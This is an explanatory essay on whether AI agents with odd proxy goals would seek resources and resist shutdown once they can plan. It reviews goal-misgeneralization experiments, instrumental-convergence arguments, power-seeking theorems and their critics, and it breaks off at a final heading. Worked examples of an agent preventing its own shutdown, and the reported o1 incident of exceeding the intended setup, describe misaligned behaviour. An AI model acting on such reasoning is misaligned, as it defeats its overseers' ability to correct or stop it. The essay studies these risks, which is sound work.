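# Do agents with odd proxy goals still seek resources and self-preservation once they can plan?

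## What are proxy goals, planning and convergent subgoals?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, whether an animal or a computer program, by rewarding some of the things it does so that it does them more often. An agent trained this way may develop a proxy goal, which is something it values because it accompanied the reward in training, not because the trainer wanted it valued. AI safety researchers care about proxy goals because an agent that has one can look perfectly obedient until its circumstances change. They disagree about what a much more capable agent would do with one. An agent that can plan might work out that almost any goal, however odd, is easier to reach if it has more resources and isn't shut down halfway.

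### How reward creates attachments

A standard experiment with rats shows the side effect in a simple form. The experimenters slide a lever into the cage, leave it there for eight seconds, and then deliver food to a cup, whatever the rat does. After a few days, some rats, which psychologists call goal-trackers, go to the cup as soon as the lever appears. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and press, sniff, nibble and bite it.

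Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled results from 1,878 rats and scored each one from −1 (all cup) to +1 (all lever). By the fourth and fifth days, two groups had formed. Among 370 rats tracked trial by trial, those scoring below −0.5 or above 0.5 made only their preferred response on more than 80% of trials, on average, while the rest switched between the two responses.

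Meyer and colleagues list three marks of a cue that has become an incentive: animals approach it, they work to obtain it, and its appearance prompts them to seek the reward again. So approaching the lever doesn't by itself prove that a rat wants it. Sign-trackers show the second and third marks more strongly than goal-trackers do. Yet *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) points out that both kinds of rat learn about equally well that the lever predicts food. The difference therefore seems to lie in how much they value the lever. Some experiments suggest that sign-trackers are less affected than goal-trackers when the food loses its value, though *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes that a more recent study contests this.

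A program can also learn a proxy goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play a maze game with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it walks over. When it reaches a chest with a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opened chests earn reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward, and an agent that hunted for keys did well.

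The researchers then reversed the ratio, using mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys had no chest to open. Occasionally it went to the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what the agent is carrying, and spent the rest of the game trying to collect them.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it goes along with reward in training and is easier to learn than the real objective, which may be because it turns up more often or depends on simpler features of the scene. Keys fit this description because the agent encounters them earlier and more often than it gets to open a chest. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love. Proxies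 can also be useful. In earlier work they cite, agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when their designers trained them on a proxy for it.

The key collector is an early result on a very simple agent, whose network had no memory of earlier frames, and people sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports. "Goal" here describes behaviour. Formally, an agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of mechanical "devices". The researchers could compute those probabilities only in a small grid world. For the key game, they suggest key-gathering as a plausible interpretation of the agent's behaviour and allow that other interpretations may fit.

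Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the result carries over to language models, which are trained on text about nearly everything and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. When he presented the strategy to GPT-4o, the model rejected it as inefficient. This is some evidence about what the model understands, but much weaker evidence about what it would come to value if trained on the game.

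### Final goals and instrumental subgoals

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is something it seeks only because that helps it get something else it values. The distinction depends on the agent's reasons, so the same object can be either. For example, getting a key is an instrumental subgoal for a player who wants to open chests, but a final goal for a player who values keys for their own sake.

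Behaviour in training may not reveal whether an agent pursues something as a means or as an end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game and expresses the two possibilities as reward rules, one that rewards only chests and one that also rewards keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two rules call for nearly the same play, apart from some keys collected a little early, so an observer who had seen only these mazes would have little evidence of which rule the agent was following. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the second rule sends the agent on long detours. The two can be told apart by making the means useless and seeing whether the agent still pursues it.

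### What makes an agent a planner

A planner is an agent that predicts the results of possible courses of action, scores them by its goals and acts on the best it finds. It needs a model that predicts what would follow from an action, a search that runs through courses of action, and a score that ranks the predicted results. Where results are uncertain, the usual rule weights each one by its probability:

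value of a plan = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome under the plan × score of the outcome)

Suppose a planner in the maze holds one key, and one chest remains. Opening the chest adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. Walking straight to the chest takes 10 steps and scores 0.90. Fetching a spare key first brings the total to 30 steps and scores 0.70, so the planner leaves the key alone. If picking up a key also adds 0.5 points, and the model and search stay the same, the direct route still scores 0.90 but the detour scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.30 = 1.20, so the planner takes the detour.

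Suppose the spare key is now behind a gate. The planner's model gives an 80% chance that pushing a nearby switch will open the gate, and the trip takes 35 steps whether or not it opens. The plan is worth 1 + (0.8 × 0.5) − 0.35 = 1.05, which is still more than 0.90. So the planner pushes the switch to get the key, although it was never rewarded for touching switches and doesn't value them in themselves.

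An agent that repeats what training reinforced tends to do certain things in certain circumstances. This tendency can be elaborate, but the agent does not arrive at it by comparing possible futures, so it has no particular reason to push an unfamiliar switch.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how far such an agent can be from planning. They trained an agent on levels of the arcade game CoinRun where the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. One part of the agent's network chooses moves, and another estimates how much reward to expect. The estimates help train the first part, but the agent doesn't use them to choose its moves. The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. Its estimates peaked just before the wall, but it kept going through all 114 times it got there. An agent that planned its moves to maximize those estimates would have stopped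 before the wall.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction within animals. Model-free learning stores how much reward a cue or an action has brought in the past, while model-based learning tracks what leads to what. On an account that Heck and colleagues review, sign-trackers rely on model-free learning and goal-trackers rely more on model-based learning. This makes it harder to generalize from rats to planners, because the rats most clearly attached to the cue seem to rely least on a model of what it leads to. But Meyer and colleagues found that most rats do some sign-tracking and some goal-tracking, so an acquired want and some capacity to look ahead can at least coexist in one animal.

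### Convergent subgoals

A convergent subgoal is an instrumental subgoal, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, that serves a wide range of final goals. The switch in the maze was not one, because it was useful for only one goal in one place.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first well-known statement of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example was a chess-playing robot. In a talk on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he claimed that without careful design such a robot would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and steal resources. The robot wouldn't need to value survival or wealth for their own sake. It would resist being turned off, for example, because it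 couldn't play chess while off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the claim more general and more guarded. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called it the instrumental convergence thesis: attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list has five entries. Omohundro's is longer, and the two match only roughly. (A utility function, in the table, is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.)

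| Omohundro's drives | Bostrom's instrumental values | Use to a chess robot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Self-preservation | It can play later games |
| Protecting the utility function from change | Goal-content integrity | Its future self will still want to play chess |
| Modelling and improving itself; acting as a rational economic agent | Cognitive enhancement | It plays better from then on |
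| Using resources efficiently | Technological perfection | It gets more chess out of the same energy |
| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition | It can run longer searches |
| Stating its goals as an explicit utility function | No separate entry | Later versions know what to aim for |
| Protecting its measure of success from corruption | No separate entry | A false count of wins adds no wins |

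Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that wants computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors.

The entry on rational economic behaviour rests on a separate argument. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its fuel, so a system able to examine itself has a reason to remove such preferences. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that this kind of pressure must turn every well-optimised agent into a maximiser of expected utility. He still thinks the broader idea is partly right, and suggests that many of the proposed subgoals are forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve one's goals.

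Bostrom attaches conditions to most of the convergent subgoals he lists. His argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose final goals extend some way into the future. A software agent that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, as long as something with the same goal continues to exist. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its own brain after settling on a rock. An agent without easy ways to obtain and use resources may find that collecting them is not worth the effort.

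### Drives on one side, attachments on the other

Bostrom objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, the kind that willpower sometimes resists. He observes that people file tax returns whatever else they want, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. Most of the behaviors Omohundro lists are similar, in that the agent arrives at them by working out what its goals require.

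A convergent drive, as the term is used from here on, is a disposition toward resources, survival or control that operates without the agent deriving it from a further goal by planning. Human fear of death looks like an example. People can give reasons for staying alive, but they also seem, as Bostrom says, to place some value on survival itself. Training could conceivably produce such a drive in the same way it produced the preference for keys, which were a resource in that game, if holding on to resources regularly coincided with reward.

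One view holds that trained agents are more likely to develop idiosyncratic proxy goals than convergent drives, meaning a general desire for resources and survival, which would be more worrying. Idiosyncratic proxy goals are particular to one agent's training history, such as a liking for keys or for a certain light. On this view, an agent with several such goals might be a nuisance or a disappointment, but liking keys has nothing to do with survival or control, so there is no obvious reason to expect the agent to resist being switched off.

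An agent with an odd proxy goal may behave much like one that seeks resources and self-preservation, if it is good enough at planning. For example, an agent that values keys will collect more of them if it is still running tomorrow and can pay for a locksmith. If it can see that, it has a reason to want to keep running and to have money.

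## Why would a planner with odd goals gather resources and avoid shutdown?

The reasoning about keys and locksmiths works for many other attachments too, such as a liking for a certain blue light. In its general form, the argument has five premises:

1. Planning drives the agent's behaviour.
2. The agent's proxy goals concern outcomes that extend beyond the moment, so what happens next week or next year affects how it scores its plans.
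3. General means, such as resources and continued operation, serve most proxy goals of this kind.
4. The benefit of these means to the agent exceeds their cost and risk.
5. The agent notices this.

If all of this is true of an agent, then at least one plan that includes gathering resources or preventing shutdown gets it more of what it values than any plan that doesn't, even after accounting for the downsides. The agent finds that plan, ranks it first and carries it out. This applies to most agents with odd proxy goals but not all, because gathering resources or preventing shutdown may not help with some goals.

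### A worked example

Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of value from each day it spends looking at a blue light, and it cares about the next 100 days. If it looks at the light from the start, it gets 100 units. If it first spends 10 days earning money for a second lamp, which doubles the value of each day, it gets 2 units a day for the remaining 90 days, or 180 units. A planner would therefore earn the money first.

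Now suppose the agent's operators intend to switch it off at the end of day 30, and it can prevent this by spending 2 days away from the light. Without the money, it gets 30 units if it lets the shutdown happen and 98 if it prevents it. It can also combine the two steps:

| | Shutdown after day 30 | Two days spent preventing shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the light from the start | 30 | 98 |
| First spend 10 days earning the money | 20 × 2 = 40 | 88 × 2 = 176 |

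The best plan is to get the money and prevent the shutdown. Preventing the shutdown gains an agent 68 extra units without the money and 136 with it, so an agent that has gathered resources has a stronger reason to avoid shutdown.

These sums don't depend on the colour of the light. They would be the same for an agent that liked keys or a particular sound, provided the money doubled the rate for that goal too. A less general resource, such as a filter that turns white lamps blue, wouldn't help an agent that collects keys. If that agent took 10 days to get the filter, it would end up with 90 units instead of 100. But it would have the same reason as before to prevent the shutdown.

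The other premises matter just as much. An agent that training has given only a habit of turning toward blue light will watch the light for 30 days until its operators switch it off, because it never compares this with the alternatives. A planner that cares only about the light it sees today won't earn the money either, since looking is worth 1 unit today and working is worth nothing. If earning the money takes 60 days, the plan yields only 40 × 2 = 80 units, and the agent does better by looking at the light from the start. And if the agent doesn't know that money buys lamps, it will expect 90 units from earning the money and will keep looking at the light instead.

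An agent like this might still gather resources because of a convergent drive, which doesn't depend on any of these sums.

### The argument from strange preferences

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, make the most sweeping version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They are writing about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the supplement, they expect such a system to care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". They don't think anyone can predict what these will be, but they think the system's means are easier to predict, just as you can predict that most drivers will have to stop for fuel without knowing where they are going. They argue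 that even a system with no instinct for self-preservation would try to survive, because its goals would probably go unachieved if it didn't.

*Resources for Chapter 3* uses "want" to mean that an AI reliably steers toward an outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like human feelings.

Having many odd wants doesn't by itself weaken the argument. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind that adds up 200 wants into one score, including an unfamiliar kind of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. A resource can raise that score without helping every want. Suppose the light, the keys and the sound each bring an agent a third of a unit a day, and money doubles only the first two. After earning the money, the agent gets 5/3 of a unit a day, or 150 units over 90 days, which is more than the 100 it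 would get without earning it. This assumes the agent can trade its wants off against each other consistently. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training an AI to use scarce resources efficiently tends to produce such consistency, though Tarsney's doubts about that kind of pressure apply here too.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues that an agent is unlikely to run out of uses for resources. Some wants can be fully satisfied. A diver will fight to reach the surface for air, for example, but doesn't keep a growing stockpile of oxygen at home. Most of an agent's wants might be like this, but if even one is never fully satisfied, the agent can always do a little better with more resources. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one particular car red could spend extra energy making sure the car was red, and then defend it against anyone who might repaint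 it.

This makes it plausible that the agent would nearly always have some use for extra resources, but it also has to find that use worth the trouble. If it is already 99.9% sure that the car is red, more checking can add at most a thousandth of the car's value, and even a little effort or risk would outweigh that. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a system so powerful that the effort and risk would be tiny. For a less powerful agent, wanting the red car is a much weaker reason to take anything from anyone.

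*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* gives two reasons to expect a trained system to plan. The first is that developers want AI to solve very hard problems. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease, but they think a cure for aging would need a system that is dogged, strategic and goal-oriented. The second is that persistence is useful even when it is aimed at a proxy. Evolution favoured people who kept trying to get a hot meal or a sharper axe over people who lazed around. If training works similarly, it could produce both the odd goals and the determination to pursue them.

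They also point to an incident with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason through problems. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts that o1 was asked to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but a mistake by the programmers had kept one of the servers from starting. The model found an open port, used it to start the server and completed the task. This is decent evidence that a trained model can find a means nobody taught it. But o1 was pursuing a goal that came with the task, so the incident is only weak evidence about whether a model would plan the same way for a goal left over from training.

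In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe instrumental convergence as, in a sense, a problem of AI trying too hard, and discuss whether developers might avoid it by building AI that can't be bothered to gather resources. In the blue-light example, laziness would remove the subgoal of earning money but not the subgoal of preventing shutdown. Suppose the agent dislikes work so much that each day of it subtracts 10 units. Earning the money would then yield 80 units instead of 180, which is less than the agent gets by just looking at the light. Preventing the shutdown would yield 78 instead of 98, still much better than the 30 it would get otherwise.

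Their own reply is that a very lazy person would be glad to create a hard-working servant, and a lazy AI could build a harder-working AI for the same reason. They predict that training against excessive effort would give "something like a surface patch", which would not last in a system capable of curing cancer. They base this on a general lesson they draw from past research, that planning to push the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than planning to push it only a little. The possibility that a lazy AI would build a harder-working one seems worth taking seriously, but the prediction that laziness won't last is much harder to assess because they don't report an experiment that tests it.

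### What makes a strategy convergent

*Instrumental convergence*, an older article on the reference website Arbital, tries to make the vague phrase "almost any goal" more precise. It starts with explorers who land on a distant planet and find giant metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can't tell whether the aliens who built these wanted to make cars or computers, but they can guess that someone built them for a purpose, because so many purposes require moving materials and energy efficiently.

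Arbital turns this into a rough test. It starts with every goal that a computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long can express, excluding those that are impractical to compute or plan with. It then considers the best plan anyone could find for each remaining goal, and calls a type of strategy convergent if at least 90% of these plans seem to use it. Arbital says the 90% threshold is arbitrary, and the test relies on intuitive judgement rather than a count. Later theorems about randomly chosen goals are more precise.

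The goals that training produces, such as a liking for keys or a light, also differ from the goals that short programs describe. They might be more local or short-lived than goals in general, in which case a strategy could pass Arbital's test and still be of little use to most trained agents. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that a system with thousands of such goals will have at least a few that are neither local nor short-lived.

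According to Arbital, an agent has a reason to use every available joule of energy if, for each plan it might follow, another plan uses one more joule and achieves its goal slightly better. An agent that makes paperclips or diamonds can make more of them with more energy. An agent that wants a single button to stay pressed can use the energy to build fortresses around it, and using up another star might raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

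A planner has reason to choose a strategy only if it is better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. In Arbital's example, a traveller could fly to San Francisco on a $20,000 ticket but has no reason to buy it, because a $400 ticket is also available. A broad strategy such as "acquire resources" is hard to beat because the only alternatives are plans that make do without more resources, while a narrow strategy such as mining resources with pickaxes has many more alternatives.

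This matters for shutdown because an agent can prevent its own shutdown in many ways. Suppose the blue-light agent could spend one day asking its operators to leave it running, and they were certain to agree. It would get 99 units, compared with 98 from the two-day method, so it would ask. The argument gives the agent a reason to keep running, but not a reason to deceive or fight anyone when asking works better. Arbital replies that cooperation must also be better than the alternatives. If a powerful paperclip maker could make far more paperclips by ignoring property rights than by respecting them, respecting them isn't a convergent strategy, even though trade would bring it more paperclips than doing nothing.

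According to Arbital, an agent won't see computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and tends to achieve more when it runs on more resources. The machine learning systems of 2016 were well short of this, according to the article. But it also describes how a system could come to seek computing power without that understanding. If programmers gave a system more computing power and it then did better at its task, training would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to the extra power. The result could look much the same from outside, although the system would have learned a habit rather than worked out a plan.

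### Similar behaviour from different values

The argument implies that agents with very different goals will behave alike in some respects, but not that they will value the same things. The blue-light agent, for example, need not value money or survival for its own sake.

An agent can seek resources without wanting them for their own sake. Bostrom illustrated this with tax returns, and Arbital uses plane tickets, which people buy because they want to go somewhere. Arbital adds that a separate desire for resources would make a paperclip maker less effective by leading it to keep materials that it could turn into paperclips.

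Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about curiosity. They argue that an AI could investigate things even if it didn't delight in discovery the way people do. It could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and investigate when the estimate is high enough.

However, an agent that gathers resources only as a planned subgoal will stop when they no longer serve its main goal. If the blue-light agent gets the chance to earn its money with only 15 days left, the detour would leave it 5 days at the doubled rate, or 10 units. It could get 15 units by looking at the light the whole time, so it will skip the money. An agent that wants money for its own sake might take the detour anyway.

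The same applies to being switched off. Suppose the operators want to shut the agent down for one day to fit a better camera, which would double the rate at which it gains value. The agent would gain 99 × 2 = 198 units over the remaining 99 days, compared with 100 if it refused, so it has a good reason to let them. Likewise, a chess program usually protects its pawns but will give one up to improve its chance of checkmate. An agent with a drive to stay on could resist the shutdown even though the upgrade would bring it more of everything else it values.

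The original contrast between odd attachments and general drives therefore still partly holds. People who know what a planner values can sometimes change its behaviour by changing which actions best serve those values. This would be harder with an agent that has many odd goals, because its operators may not know what most of them are and might remove one reason to avoid shutdown while leaving several others in place.

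An agent can also have both planned subgoals and drives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final goals, as people did. The imagined AI that cares about elegant use of memory is an example, since it acquired that preference when the habit was useful for some other goal and kept it afterwards. In their book, a fictional AI called Sable comes out of training with tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill and never to waste a scarce resource. As they explain in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, it pursues knowledge neither purely to solve the maths problems in front of it nor for the joy of knowing things. An agent like Sable might go on saving resources even if it lost interest in its other goals.

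## For what share of possible goals is keeping options open the best plan?

Premise 3 is that general means, such as resources and continued operation, serve most proxy goals. One way to test this is to define a range of possible goals and calculate what share of them favour keeping options open. In a simple model where an agent either shuts down or enters a room with three resting places, 75% of goals favour the room, and the share rises as the room gets bigger. However, this calculation treats goals as random draws, and its implications for goals that come from training are much less clear.

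### The model and its measure of power

Most of the formal results use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting over time. It consists of a set of states and the actions available in each one. The next state, which may be partly random, depends only on the agent's current state and action. Each state has a reward, a number that represents how much the agent values spending one step there. A reward function is the full list of these numbers, and it represents the agent's goal.

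A discount factor, written γ, shrinks the value of rewards that come later:

value = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent that follows an optimal policy is in effect a perfect planner.

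In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions. In one of their examples, an agent is at a junction with three exits. One exit leads to shutdown, a single state the agent can never leave. The right exit leads to a room with two states, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The left exit also leads to a room with two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other after one step.

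They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent that starts there can do on average across a range of goals:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (value of the best policy − reward of the starting state)

The formula excludes the starting state's reward because the agent can't control it. The factor in front converts a total over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent gets the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2. In the right-hand room the agent can rest in the better of two states, so its power there is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. In the left-hand room a very patient agent's power is about 0.58, because it can spend only every other step in the state where it can't rest, even if it prefers that state.

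### A vote among relabeled goals

These numbers depend on the range of goals. If every goal in the range rewarded only the shutdown state, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore consider relabelings of a reward function, which keep the same rewards but shuffle which state gets which. To compare two states, they count the relabelings under which each has more power than the other. A state counts as more powerful for "most" goals if its count is at least as high as the other's, whichever reward function they start from.

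Everything the agent can do in the left-hand room has a match in the right-hand room, using different states. The proof uses this to pair reward functions. Whenever a reward function makes the left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the right better. Each reward function that favors the left therefore has its own counterpart that favors the right, so those favoring the left can't outnumber those favoring the right. Similar reasoning shows that going right is the best action for most goals, at any discount factor.

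Few environments are this symmetrical, but Turner and colleagues prove a result that needs less symmetry. It applies to an agent so patient that it cares only about its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends not to end up in any given resting state, such as shutdown. For example, if going left in Pac-Man means running into a ghost, most reward functions favour going another way, because the player can then still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Yet most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

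The result is about where the agent ends up, not every step on the way. In another of the paper's examples, moving to a more powerful state is a detour for most goals. The paper contains only a conjecture, not a proof, that very patient agents would accumulate resources. So the theorems support premise 3 better for continued operation than for resources.

### The share for a very patient agent

Winning or tying a vote is a much weaker result than 75%. The 75% figure comes from a simpler case, in which the agent chooses between shutdown and a room with k states where it can rest forever. Shutdown also gives its own reward at every step. The k + 1 rewards are independent draws from one distribution, with no ties.

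A very patient agent can ignore the rewards it passes on the way, so it goes to whichever state has the highest reward. Each of the k + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for 1/(k + 1) of goals and the room is best for the other k/(k + 1).

Suppose the three resting states and shutdown have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, in some order. There are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in 6 of these, and the room is better in the other 18, which is 75%.

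| Resting states in the room | Share of goals that favour the room |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

These shares can change if the agent is less patient, and so also counts the rewards on the way, or if staying on carries a penalty. If each step of resting in the room reduced the agent's reward by 0.4, the room would be better in only 12 of the 24 cases, because the agent would now choose shutdown whenever the reward for shutdown was 0.6.

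### Goals that fit the training

Trained proxies don't look much like goals drawn at random. The agent in the maze game probably came to favour keys because it ran into them early and often, and it would have had no similar reason to favour a random patch of wall. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some relabelings may be more likely in practice than others.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to close this gap by considering only goals compatible with training, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, these include goals that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end. The paper builds on *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022),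 which extended the earlier theorems to agents that don't choose optimally.

Suppose the trained agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and neither choice leads to a state it visited in training. Its behaviour in training then gives no information about the rewards of the states ahead. Shuffling those rewards among the states would produce a goal that fits the training just as well.

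In this model, shutdown gives its reward only once, while a state the agent can keep returning to gives its reward each time. If γ is 0.9, resting in such a state forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times a single reward. Suppose the reward is 10 for shutdown and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for three resting states. Carrying on is worth at most 8, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the 10 with any of the other three rewards makes the agent carry on. For example, after a swap with the 0.8, carrying on is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 0.8.

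Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three partners that don't, and no two of these goals share a partner. So at least 3/4 of the compatible goals favour carrying on. If there are n states that the agent can return to often enough, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

The true share can be much higher than this minimum. If rewards are drawn independently between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and shutdown gives reward only once, only about 1 goal in 4,000 favours shutdown over a room with three resting states. The earlier calculation gave 1 in 4, mainly because it assumed the agent kept receiving reward after shutdown. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the goal. An agent that values looking at a blue light gets nothing more after being shut down, but an agent that wants a door to stay closed may get what it wants whether or not it is running.

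Krakovna and Kramar list what they have to assume:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Each compatible goal is equally likely to be the one it learns.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent is patient enough.
- The new situation doesn't lead back to any state from training.

Some of these matter a great deal. For example, if every resting state gave a reward of −1 per step and shutdown gave −1 once, carrying on would be worth −10 and the agent would shut down.

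The last assumption, that every compatible goal is equally likely, also fits proxy goals poorly. The key collector behaved oddly in new mazes because it was still interested in keys, but under this assumption, what an agent values in a new situation is unrelated to what it valued in the old ones. For simplicity, Krakovna and Kramar treat a goal as a separate reward for each state, whereas a liking for keys gives similar rewards to all the states that involve keys. Their result is a useful answer to the worry that training rules out most goals that lead an agent to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't establish how often the goals that training actually produces would do so.

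### How easily could the agent have had other goals?

Thorstad objects that we learn little about any actual agent from relabeling its goals. Suppose the agent at the junction values shutdown at 3, each of the two states in the left-hand room at 2, and each of the two in the right-hand room at 1. It will shut down, even though other assignments of the same numbers would send it into one of the rooms. These relabelings matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead.

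He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. With different genes and a different upbringing, he might have had these values the other way round, but not easily. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of relabelings that favour a crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He expects a superintelligent agent to be similar, and to conclude that shutting itself off is better than disempowering humanity even if its training is far from perfect.

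This is a strong objection to reading 75% as the probability that a real agent will avoid shutdown. It is weaker against the argument from odd proxy goals, which doesn't depend on training picking goals at random. It depends only on training sometimes leaving an agent with a goal its trainers didn't intend, and on the agent achieving more of that goal by staying on. In the blue-light example, the agent gained 68 units by preventing its shutdown, and calculating that gain involved no relabeling.

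### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that the count is easy to reverse. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep and can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so by the same theorem going there is the best plan under most relabelings. With nine dream states and three ordinary resting states, a very patient agent with random rewards would choose Dreamland for 75% of goals (9/12).

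Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers could solve the problem by telling agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states no longer matters, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

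The second option seems right, and it weakens the argument about planners less than it weakens the theorem. The blue-light agent would value every dream state at zero, since none of them contains the light. Nine worthless states are no better than one, so it would stay out of Dreamland for the same reason that it avoids shutdown. If an agent's goals treat all the dream states as one outcome but distinguish the three ordinary ones, the count is again 3/4 in favour of the room. But using that figure requires knowing which differences the agent cares about, and the count doesn't show that. For the same reason, Dreamland would work as a safety measure only for agents that value something in it.

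### Three biases in random desires

Even random goals may favour keeping options open less than people often assume. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are selected randomly. By this he means that no possible world is expected to satisfy her better than any other, that she is as likely to value a world a given amount above the average as below it, and that how she values one world is independent of how she values the rest. A world here is a full description that includes what Sia herself did.

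In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. When there are more than two acts, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

One bias is toward acts that leave less to chance. For this result, he also assumes that the desires follow a normal distribution. A gamble's value is an average of the values of its possible results, so it tends to fall in the middle and is less often the best option. If Sia has two acts with certain results and one that is a coin flip between two worlds, she will choose the coin flip about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. This doesn't obviously favour survival or self-improvement. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent running may make the future less predictable, and Sia may not know what she would choose after an upgrade.

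Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her choose the first. Changing them then leads to one outcome, while keeping them lets her pick whichever of two other outcomes she likes better. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times out of three. This supports the inclusion of goal preservation on Bostrom's list, at least in simple cases like this.

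The third bias is toward choices that allow more choices later. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are 26 prizes and she values each at random, the first is her favourite 1 time in 26, so she turns it down about 96% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the room with resting states, and to that extent Gallow agrees with the theorems.

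But keeping more choices open can mean risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps her alive, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she will usually play. Gallow also doubts that a bias toward more choices would lead Sia to eliminate people. Other agents tend to force decisions, so a future without them might involve fewer.

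The roulette example works because Sia can assign a separate random value to every way the game might go. The blue-light agent would take the safe option, since roulette could deprive it of days with the light and would give it nothing in return. So Gallow makes a good case that random desires alone don't produce a general tendency toward survival or resources. More structured goals may still produce one, but the argument for that has to rest on facts about those goals.

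### Power as a wider range of prospects

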